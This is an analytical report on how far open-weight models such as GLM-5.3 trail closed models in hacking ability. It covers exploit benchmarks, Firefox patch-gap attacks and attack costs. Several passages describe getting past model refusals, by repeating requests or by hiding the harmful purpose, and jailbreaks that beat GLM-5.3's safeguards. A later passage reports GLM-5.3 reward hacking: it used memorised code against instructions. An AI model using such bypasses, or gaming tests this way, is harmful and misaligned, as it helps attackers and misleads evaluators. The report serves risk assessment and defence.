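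The number of complete exploits supports the higher score. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 reached the top level on 8 of the 41 flaws, including 7 where it achieved arbitrary code execution. Opus 4.8 reached the top level once, and GLM-5.2 never did. The testers ran the submitted code to confirm what it could do, so models got no credit for only describing a plausible attack.

日本時事新聞 also reports that GLM-5.3 took 74 hours of computing time and about $679 in estimated fees to attempt all 41 flaws, or roughly $17 per flaw. GLM-5.3 used more tokens than Opus 4.8 to reach the lowest scoring level, but because of its lower price, it cost $3.70 on average, compared with $7.26 for Opus 4.8.

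### Filters and refusals

CAISI switched off the external filters of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for these tests, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 also tested American models without their filters. The scores are therefore useful for estimating catch-up time, but they are a poor guide to what attackers can use today, because the public versions have the filters on. For example, the joint assessment's 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models doesn't measure how much a criminal would gain by using a closed model.

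CAISI tested safeguards separately, using the public versions of closed models. On 10 ExploitBench tasks, it recorded how long each model worked before refusing or being stopped by a filter. GLM-5.2 never refused in up to 300 turns. It did refuse most of 30 openly malicious requests, and known jailbreaks did not help much. An attacker could apparently avoid its refusals by asking for technical work without stating a harmful purpose.

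Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the joint assessment either. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

CAISI did not test copies of GLM-5.2 with the refusal training removed. Removing it would probably have made little difference to the model's exploit score, since the model did not refuse the work anyway.

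### How the harness changed a result

The Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3 went badly wrong. The model scored 0.61 points out of 16, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had scored 2.80 with the same set-up. Taken at face value, the scores meant Z.ai's newer model was much worse at writing exploits.

The testers then found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that scores an exploit on 32 of the 41 flaws, so any working code it had written for those flaws earned nothing. The harness had also mishandled the model's reasoning, so the testers changed three settings to make it explicitly turn on reasoning mode, keep the reasoning it received, and send earlier reasoning back to the model at each step.

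GLM-5.3's score rose from 0.61 to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only from 2.80 to 3.37. 日本時事新聞 reports that the institute could not say how much each change contributed. The Opus 4.8 score is the one the institute published on October 2, before it changed the settings, which is another reason to treat that comparison as approximate.

AISI and CAISI may also have underestimated open-weight models with their standard harnesses, though probably by much less. As a precaution with GLM-5.2, CAISI used the settings Z.ai recommends and checked that it could reproduce two of the scores Z.ai had published for general ability. The Japanese institute warns that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions does not prove the model lacks it.

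Other features of ExploitBench may make models look more capable than they are. All 41 flaws are already known, and the models may have seen analyses, patches or even exploits for them during training, so a high score does not show that a model can find new flaws or attack software it has never seen. The test also runs V8 alone, while a real browser isolates V8 in a sandbox that an attacker who controls V8 must still escape to take over the computer.

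Public tests can mislead in this way, and CAISI found a possible example outside hacking. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a private software-engineering test that models could not have seen in training.

### The time an official test takes

An official result can be out of date when it appears. On October 2, the Japanese institute reported that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3 had by then been available to download for about a month. CAISI was faster and published its assessment of GLM-5.3 around three weeks after the weights came out. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared before the weights did, which was possible because Moonshot had already opened hosted access.

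The Japanese institute suggests using such tests to decide which software to patch first. If a new open-weight model has exploited a known flaw, an organisation would check whether it runs the affected version, whether outsiders can reach that software and whether the fix is in place. According to 日本時事新聞, the institute has not yet tested whether this leads to better decisions.

The October 30 test appears to be the latest official one. Moonshot has since released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which leads open-weight models in general ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company deliberately reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities, so it may be weaker at hacking than one would expect from its general scores. An official test would need to check both the released model and a version retrained to restore those abilities.

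## Benchmark indices and trend lines

Independent research groups estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking ability by about six months. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months from an index of many cyber benchmarks. Earlier that year, Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated 5.7 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. The lag in general ability has mostly been shorter, at about three to four months.

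### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI published its estimate on October 16. It applies to GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on the index.

The meaning of this figure depends on the date we count back from. Six to seven months before October 16 is mid-March to mid-April, which includes the release of Mythos Preview on April 7. Counting back from late August, when GLM-5.3's weights were released, gives late January to late February, when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out. GLM-5.3 could therefore have caught up with the April jump or only reached the level before it. It came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which fits the count from October better, but that test covers only one skill.

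As of June 2026, Epoch AI built the index from about fifteen benchmarks:

| Type of test | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Self-contained security puzzles | AISI's challenges at four difficulty levels, Cybench, InterCode-CTF, OpenAI's capture-the-flag set |
| Crashing or exploiting flawed software | CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CVE-Bench, SCONE-Bench, XBOW-Web |
| Attacks with many steps | AISI's two cyber ranges, OpenAI's 15 cyber ranges, CyScenarioBench |
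| Other skills | NL2Bash (turning plain instructions into computer commands), CTI-REALM (writing rules that detect intruders) |

ExploitGym has 898 flaws from the V8 engine, the Linux kernel and other programs. SCONE-Bench has 405 smart contracts (programs that hold money on the Ethereum blockchain) that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. CTI-REALM is the only one of these benchmarks that tests defence.

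Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a flaw. When Epoch AI built the index, it knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models still had room to improve. The 6-to-7-month figure is therefore weak evidence about the lag in finding flaws, which may be shorter. Epoch AI cites a report by the startup AISLE that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it unaided.

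To put all these tests on one scale, Epoch AI adapted the method of its general index. As Epoch AI explains, that method fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each benchmark, which gives the score to expect from a model of a given ability. Such a curve has this form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

Here C is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. CAISI's formula for single tasks omits a, so it treats all tasks as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. Giving each benchmark its own slope lets the index give more weight to the benchmarks that separate models well.

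The curve also shows why a benchmark loses its value as models approach the maximum score, a condition known as saturation. Near the maximum, a large difference in ability can produce only a small difference in scores. If a is 1, a one-point gain in ability raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 95% only to 98%.

Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score on ExploitGym because the benchmark's developers estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allow the attack the test requires. Epoch AI reports that setting the perfect score at any level of 50% or more would have given similar results.

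The scores come from sources including AISI's charts, public leaderboards and developers' model reports. Most benchmarks average the results of single attempts, but SCONE-Bench counts a success if any of 8 attempts works, and OpenAI's ranges allow 16. This difference matters little as long as every model on a given benchmark gets the same number of attempts. Uneven coverage is probably a bigger problem. OpenAI's private tests appear in the index through reports on its own models, so the scores of open-weight models presumably rest on fewer tests.

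In its June analysis, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. So a lag calculated from the same kind of data is probably less certain than a range of 6 to 7 months suggests.

### Saturated and familiar tests

CyberGym shows that a single benchmark can be misleading. Models read descriptions of 1,507 past flaws in real programs and must produce an input that makes each program crash. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8% and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. This benchmark alone would suggest that open-weight models had no lag, but Axios reports that GLM-5.3 trailed both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, on ExploitBench.

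The CyberGym scores of GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 differ by about 10 tasks out of 1,507, which could be due to chance. Epoch AI had already judged the benchmark essentially saturated in June. It found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague, and that the instructions did not make clear that the model must use the flaw described. According to Anthropic, the best models cause a crash more than 95% of the time if any flaw counts. Some of the remaining failures are therefore misunderstandings, which are weak evidence about hacking ability.

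As with ExploitBench, models may have seen the answers in training, since CyberGym uses old flaws and Cybench uses tasks from past competitions. This contamination distorts the measured lag only if it helps one group of models more than the other.

*How far behind are open models* found some evidence that it does, or that open-weight developers tune their models more closely to public tests. The paper compared public and private benchmarks of general ability and concluded that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because testers who want to keep a private benchmark secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose copies may perform worse.

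It is unclear whether this applies to hacking. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on both AISI's narrow tasks and CAISI's cyber tests, which included public benchmarks. A twofold distortion would probably have made those results disagree.

### Lyptus Research's time horizons

Lyptus Research avoided some of these problems by measuring difficulty as the time a task takes humans. For its study, Peters and Jack Payne extended earlier work by Peters in which each model had only one attempt at each task.

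*Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) lists the study's seven task sets. NL2Bash and CyBashBench test short commands; InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF and Cybench contain capture-the-flag challenges; and CVEBench and CyberGym use flaws from real software. Ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate how long an expert would need for each of the 291 tasks. A summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, says these times range from 5 seconds to 6.8 hours.

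For each model, the researchers estimated the length of task it would complete half the time. GPT-2, from 2019, managed tasks of about 30 seconds, according to The Decoder. In February 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours and Opus 4.6 reached 3.2, about 8.5 doublings in seven years. The fitted doubling time was 9.8 months across the whole period, but 5.7 months for models released since 2024. The two newest closed models were above both trend lines.

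The best recent open-weight model in the study was GLM-5, which Z.ai released on February 11, 2026. Its lag of 5.7 months would match it to a closed model from August 2025, but Clark's list of tested models includes none from that month, so the lag was presumably measured against the trend line. Since the lag equals the recent doubling time, GLM-5's horizon would be half the trend's value for its release date. GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 were both above the trend, so their horizons would be more than twice as long as GLM-5's.

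AISI's trend supports the pace that Lyptus found. Using different tasks and requiring 80% reliability, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. The horizons vary much more between studies than the pace does. In June 2025, Peters estimated a horizon of 6 minutes for the best models. The later study's trend would put models of that date closer to an hour, so most of the rise to three hours must come from new tasks, new time estimates and a different set-up. Horizons from different studies should therefore not be compared.

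### How much a larger budget changes

For planners, the study's most important result may be the effect of the token budget. Increasing it fivefold raised GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is log2(10.5 / 3.1) = 1.76 doublings, or about 10 months of progress, almost twice GLM-5's lag. If an open-weight model gained as much from the extra tokens as GPT-5.3 Codex did, a tester who gave it ten million tokens and a closed model two million could find no lag at all.

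Five times the tokens is 2.32 doublings of the budget, so each doubling of the budget added about 0.76 doublings of the horizon. If that rate holds throughout, an attacker could make up one doubling of the horizon, or 5.7 months, with about 2.5 times the tokens. An attacker may therefore be able to get the abilities of a closed model from six months ago out of today's open-weight model by paying for a longer run.

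There are two reasons to treat this as an upper estimate. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that Lyptus reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. A second attempt helps even without more tokens per attempt, because a model that solves a task half the time will solve it at least once in two attempts 75% of the time. The new horizon of 10.5 hours is also longer than the longest task in the study, so it depends on extending the fitted curve beyond the data.

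Open-weight models may also gain less from larger token budgets. AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from large budgets, but GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of AISI's cyber range with tokens left. If closed models gain more, raising the limit for both would lengthen the measured lag. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its trend because the newest models succeed so often without one that it cannot calculate a horizon.

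Findings about what a closed model can do should include the token budget. For example, "GPT-5.3 Codex succeeds on three-hour tasks half the time with two million tokens" lets a planner compare that model with an open-weight one, whose users can choose a larger budget.

### The lag in general ability

Estimates of the lag in general ability are more common and usually shorter. In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of 3 months on its general index, with a gap of about 7 points. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of 4 months and a gap of 8 points. This one-month difference doesn't show that the lag grew, because the scores are too uncertain. For example, Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model that spring, scored 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3.

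Raschka used a different index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and found no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and scored 337, against 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The shorter lag is the relevant one because an attacker can download either model.

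Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 7 months in hacking, compared with 4 months in general ability. One likely reason is that a complete attack requires a model to stay on course through many dependent steps. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* placed GLM-5.2 in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On self-contained tasks, it showed comparable technical depth but was less reliable. It solved none of the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench, where the three closed models did better.

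On a harder test with open-ended research goals, GLM-5.2 inspected source code, wrote its own tools and investigated odd behaviour, but never completed an attack. A general index made up mostly of shorter tasks would capture little of this weakness.

Some closed models share this weakness. In the CyScenarioBench scores that Epoch AI collected, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark got 0%, while Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%. The long lag in complete attacks may therefore partly reflect rapid recent progress by a few closed models.

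However, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to a six-month-old model in general ability but to a four-month-old one in hacking. Hacking therefore doesn't always lag more than general ability, so adding a fixed number of months to an estimate of the general lag would not correct it for hacking.

Developers can also change a model's hacking ability separately from its general ability. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, Axios reports, while Moonshot deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive skills. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied at 60 points on Artificial Analysis's general index. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 52% in the Japanese test and Kimi K3 scored 32% in the British and American one. A planner who relied on the general score would have treated the two models as equally dangerous.

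The lag also varies by skill outside hacking. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models were about 7 months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

### Why the estimates differ

The four main estimates of the cyber lag concern different models and measure different things:

| Source | Open-weight model | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, early 2026 | GLM-5 | Length of tasks completed half the time | 5.7 months |
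| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Nearest closed model on narrow tasks and a cyber range | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nearest closed model on several cyber tests | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Past closed models on a cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's range lies within AISI's, but neither confirms the other, because AISI published its result before GLM-5.3 came out. The dates may explain much of the difference between Epoch AI's range and the four-month results. If Epoch AI counted back from October 16, about a month and a half of its lag built up after Z.ai released the weights. The lag at release would then have been roughly 4.5 to 5.5 months, close to the four to five months that the ExploitBench results imply for catching up with Mythos Preview.

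The lag also depends on the tasks, since GLM-5.2 was further behind on AISI's cyber range than on its narrow tasks. Epoch AI's index combines both types with hard exploit tests, so there is no reason to expect it to show the same lag as the narrow tasks alone.

The choice of closed models for comparison also affects the measured lag. Epoch AI includes Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use at first. Leaving it out would shorten the lag, because the first closed model to reach a high score would then have a later date. Some benchmark results come from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in ability, and others come from the much stronger April version. Epoch AI treats these as separate models, because mixing their scores would make the closed frontier look weaker than it was.

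The rise from about four months in July to six to seven months in October is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind. AISI's comparison of 2025 with 2026, which found a narrower gap, is better evidence about the trend.

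## Working attacks built with open-weight models

By October 2026, an open-weight model could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks on the current version of the browser for about $1,000 each. Benchmark averages don't show whether a model can finish a task an attacker would want done, so several researchers tested open-weight models on such tasks. GLM-5.3 built browser exploits about as often as April's best closed model, but it completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks.

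### Exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine

One of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting access to Mythos Preview in April was the model's skill at building exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, call this skill a step-change over earlier models. They were most concerned that Mythos Preview could both turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine those blocks into a complete attack.

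On September 29, Fasano and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities. They used ExploitBench, the test of 41 known flaws in V8. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12% and 14%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

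The totals don't show how many different flaws each model could exploit. With ten attempts per flaw, 50 successes could mean that GLM-5.3 exploited five flaws every time or several dozen flaws once or twice each. The difference would matter to an attacker who needs a way into one particular browser version.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and may benefit if governments and customers consider open-weight models dangerous, so the Japanese government test is a useful check. In that test, GLM-5.3 reached the highest level on 8 of the 41 flaws, given one attempt per flaw. At a 12% success rate, we would expect about 5, so the two results are compatible.

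In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked against safeguarded Claude models. This comparison needs more caution, because a company has probably already defended its own models against the techniques it knows. Another tester might find a smaller difference. AISI, for example, had made some progress towards defeating Anthropic's filters. It is more certain that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak, since Epoch AI and Irregular met no refusals when they gave the model offensive hacking work.

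Similar results to Mythos Preview did not put GLM-5.3 level with the frontier of August. Baptista and Chen, writing for Reuters, report Z.ai's own comparison with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in 2 hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in 6 hours | 130 | 247 |

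With four more hours in the timed test, GLM-5.3 completed another 25 tasks and Mythos 5 another 66. An attacker could not have closed this gap just by running the open-weight model longer, at least within six hours.

### From a published fix to a working attack

ExploitBench uses old flaws, which most users' browsers no longer have. Epoch AI tested a more immediate danger, the patch gap, which is the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers.

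The gap exists because Mozilla develops Firefox in public. As Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, Mozilla publishes the source code of a fix before it ships the new version. It describes the fix as an ordinary improvement and gives no details of the flaw. But anyone who recognises what the change repairs learns of a weakness in the version people are still using.

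Exploiting such a weakness used to require a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a strong closed model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 had changed that. The researchers imitated an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. They gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, and it then chose the flaws itself and worked without help.

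The goal was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything. An attacker could use this to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

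Six releases came out in about 40 days, so each was current for a little under a week. An attacker who needed two days to build an exploit would still have had four or five days to use it, and longer against people who put off updating.

The $1,000 figure leaves out startup costs. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic offline environment and preliminary testing. A criminal would not need to reproduce that environment but would probably also pay for some failed experiments. The first exploit might therefore cost much more than $1,000, and later ones about $1,000 each.

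The six successes were also not fully independent, because all the attacks on the most recent versions combined a flaw from the patch gap with the same unpublished second flaw. Mozilla fixed the second flaw in Firefox 159 on October 27, after Epoch AI reported it, so attacks on later versions should be harder. But GLM-5.3 had only public information to work from, so it presumably found the second flaw itself.

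A similar study of Mythos Preview gives some idea of how far behind GLM-5.3 was. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reported that Mythos Preview had built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. (An N-day is a flaw for which a fix is already public.)

Six out of six looks better than 8 out of 18, but the tasks were different. Mythos Preview's exploits had to run the attacker's code, while GLM-5.3's had to read a file. GLM-5.3 could also choose among all the fixes in a release, and one usable flaw was enough. If a model can exploit 8 in 18 fixes, and each fix is an independent chance, a release with five security fixes gives it at least one exploit with this probability:

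1 − (10/18)^5 ≈ 95%

A model that fails on most individual fixes can therefore still succeed against almost every release. The two studies show that GLM-5.3 could do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview within about five months of that model, but they can't show that it did the work equally well.

Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 more on similar attacks against Chrome, and none succeeded. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a more capable open-weight model might have succeeded.

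Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026), an automated news summary, says that GLM-5.3 Flash, a lighter version of GLM-5.3, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 in Anthropic's study. This seems to contradict the failure on Chrome, but the targets probably differed, and a known flaw in an old version is much easier to exploit than the current release.

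When software makers keep their code private, attackers have to work out the fix from the finished program. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could do this too. Given 21 fixes to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, it built 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Epoch AI has not tested whether open-weight models can do the same, so its Firefox result applies most directly to open-source software.

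An exploit is also only one step of an attack. A criminal with the Firefox exploit would still have to get people to visit the web page, avoid detection and make money from what the page collected. But Anthropic notes that building the exploit has usually been the step most limited by scarce expertise.

### Attacks with several stages

Irregular's test of GLM-5.3 covers more of the sequence. Its 13 scenarios draw on real incidents and require a model to choose a path through a simulated network, coordinate steps that depend on each other and recover when an approach fails. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 refused none of the scenarios and completed three, working across several machines and repairing its own scripts. GLM-5.2 had completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attacks.

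Irregular counted a scenario as completed if the model succeeded at least once, so the result of 3 in 13 is not comparable with Mythos Preview's 29.2% on the same benchmark, which is the share of all runs that succeeded.

According to Pogorelec, Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August 2026, so open-weight models reached the start of that progression about eight months later. The gap could be a little shorter if Kimi K3, which completed an AISI cyber range in July, would also have completed some of Irregular's scenarios.

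Irregular found a problem with a different set of tests, in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had put into open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs the testers examined, code that the model reconstructed from memory helped it succeed. A model that remembers the original program can locate the flaw by comparing the original with the altered version. This does not help with an undiscovered flaw in real software, because the remembered version contains the flaw too.

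The 80% of successes that involved remembered code should not all be dismissed. In some runs the code gave the model an early clue, while in others it only supported something the model had already found. The tests also did not forbid using it. In another set of tests, however, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, meaning that a model produces the expected answer while avoiding the work the test is supposed to measure.

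A tester who checks only the answers would overestimate how well a model that uses memorised code can find new flaws. The effect on the lag is less clear, because Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too. The finding gives little reason to doubt the three completed attacks, where the model had to reach targets in a network.

### Cheap models and repeated attempts

An open-weight model can be useful to an attacker without matching the frontier. Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, describes an August report by XBOW, a company that uses AI to test software security. XBOW looked at a group of cheaper models that included the open-weight GLM-5.2 and several closed models, such as Opus 4.7. By August, models of this class could largely complete moderately complex tasks on their own, which they had struggled to do about six months earlier.

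Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, told Johnson that the cheaper models had become good enough to be worth using, which mattered more than whether they had caught up with the frontier. Their low price let users run them for longer, and in some cases they could then outperform a more capable model. Half a year earlier this didn't work, because an open-weight model would lose track of a long task.

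The reason is easier to see from the average cost of a success:

cost per success = cost per attempt / probability of success

In the Japanese ExploitBench test, GLM-5.3 reached the highest level, a complete exploit, on 8 of the 41 flaws, while GLM-5.2 reached it on none. GLM-5.3's attempts cost about $679 in total, or roughly $85 per complete exploit, including the failed attempts. Its average score was about two and a half times that of GLM-5.2, but this ratio understates the practical change. GLM-5.2's cost per complete exploit is unknown, and an attacker using it might have paid for any number of attempts without getting one.

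The calculation assumes that the attacker can recognise a success and that failures do no harm. Both assumptions are true when someone builds an exploit on their own computer, but both may be false inside a company's network.

XBOW also found that the ranking of models depends on the task. It judged Mythos Preview exceptional at reasoning about source code but less effective at exploiting the flaws it found, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's results. When XBOW tested attacks on running web applications, it found that interacting with the live system mattered more than reading the code. GPT-5.5 did very well at this, missing 10% of the flaws compared with 40% for GPT-5, and it found more without the source code than GPT-5 did with it. An open-weight model could therefore be close to Mythos Preview on web applications but far behind GPT-5.5.

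### What a better harness adds

Attackers can also improve the harness. Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* compared open-weight models with Anthropic's Opus at finding bugs, using Claude Code as one of the harnesses. The open-weight models trailed Opus on the harder targets, but a good harness closed most of the gap.

One of the models, GLM-5.1, matched Opus on every measure. It has the same base model as GLM-5, and Iozzo concludes that post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from large amounts of text, matters more than architecture. A harness may therefore help less when a model has already had the right training.

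An experiment with closed models suggests how much the harness can matter. Johnson reports that Anthropic set teams of AI agents to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents that worked separately found 21 flaws, while agents that shared information found 266. The coordinated team found almost 13 times as many flaws with about four times as many tokens (27 million against 6.5 million). The extra tokens alone do not explain the difference, unless the returns on them rise steeply.

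Open-weight models may benefit less from this kind of teamwork. In a separate Anthropic experiment where agents built a video game together, Opus 4.6 coordinated badly and produced poor results. GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, but that does not mean it would coordinate as badly.

These results concern finding flaws, and a harness that helps a model read more code may not help it through a long attack. Nobody has shown that a better harness would have got GLM-5.2 past the step where it stalled on AISI's cyber range. When a closed model's result is about finding flaws, planners should expect a good harness to help open-weight models match it sooner. For complete attacks, the evidence is too limited to say how much sooner.

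### The lag for a particular capability

GLM-5.3 performed close to a closed model about five months older at building browser exploits, while Barry put it 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's broad cyber index. The two estimates could differ only because Epoch AI published its figure about a month and a half after the weights came out, rather than because the lag varies by skill.

Catch-up times for separate skills, all measured to the release of GLM-5.3's weights, are better evidence:

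| Capability | First closed model | Time until GLM-5.3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Completing some of Irregular's multi-stage attacks | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | about 8 months |
| Building V8 exploits about as often as Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | between 4 and 5 months |
| Building V8 exploits as well as Mythos 5 | Mythos 5, June 2026 | not reached after more than 2 months |

The first two rows differ by more than three months for the same open-weight model. Each relies on a single benchmark, so the exact difference is uncertain, but GLM-5.2's results show a similar pattern, with a larger lag on AISI's cyber range than on narrow tasks. An average across such skills can be accurate and still give the wrong date for each of them.

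An average can also hide a sudden improvement. Epoch AI notes that many of the benchmarks people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturated. The two models' scores were similar even though Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits. The difference became clear only with newer tests such as ExploitBench. A planner using the older tests could have concluded that an open-weight model equal to GPT-5.5 was also equal to Mythos Preview.

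The date that matters therefore depends on what a finding describes. If it describes a model carrying out a whole attack alone, unrestricted actors have that capability only when an open-weight model can do every necessary step. If criminals can already do the other steps, the date that matters is when an open-weight model can do the one they can't. A group that already runs fraudulent websites and sells stolen passwords, for example, would not need a model that can cross a company network. It could have used the Firefox exploits in September, when GLM-5.3 still failed most of Irregular's multi-stage attacks.

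## Why the lag grows or shrinks, and what forecasters expected

In August 2026, an open-weight model reached part of Mythos Preview's hacking ability months before most forecasters expected. Its developer, Z.ai, says it achieved this by further training one of its existing models. Copying from closed models may also have shortened the lag, while a shortage of computing power probably lengthened it. The measured lag also depends on when developers release their models and to whom, so it can change even when no developer's technical ability has.

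### More training on the same base model

Building a language model starts with training a base model on a huge amount of text, which is slow and expensive. The next stage, post-training, relies largely on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3", Z.ai wrote in its launch post, which Blanco quotes. The company announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 59 days after it released GLM-5.2. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.2 completed 39 of 869 ExploitGym tasks within six hours, and GLM-5.3 completed 130.

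Most of the change was in the amount and variety of practice. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) describes how Z.ai placed GLM-5.3 in simulated developer workstations and gave it programming tasks, some of which took days. AI agents built these environments because Z.ai needed more than its staff could make. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and then graded the model's work. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a grader's verdicts counted only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one.

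Z.ai's account is credible, though only Z.ai can confirm it. The two models have the same design and size, and two months would be very little time to train a new base model with 753 billion parameters. Blanco notes that DeepSeek took the same approach with V4 Flash, keeping the architecture and replacing the post-training.

This matters for planning because the slow stage may already be finished when a closed model shows a new ability. Anyone with GLM-5.2's weights, enough hardware and suitable tasks could in principle have tried the same training. It is unclear how far a developer can push one base model this way. If the next jump at the frontier depends on much larger base models, more post-training may not be enough to match it.

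### Hacking skill as a by-product of coding

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, said in a talk that Mythos's cyber abilities were an unintended result of reinforcement learning meant to improve its coding, according to Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026). This is plausible, since writing an exploit also means reading unfamiliar code, testing ideas and fixing what fails.

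If hacking skill comes with coding skill, open-weight developers should be able to follow quickly. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* guesses that a model can learn most of the necessary skills by becoming superhuman at coding. Public code is plentiful, so it should be easier for open-weight models to stay close to the frontier here than in medicine or law. The article's main uncertainty is how much expert security knowledge went into Mythos.

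GLM-5.3 supports this view only in part. Z.ai calls the model's cyber ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But the company also deliberately added training tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model's skill at building exploits grew even more than its skill at finding flaws, which Z.ai had not planned.

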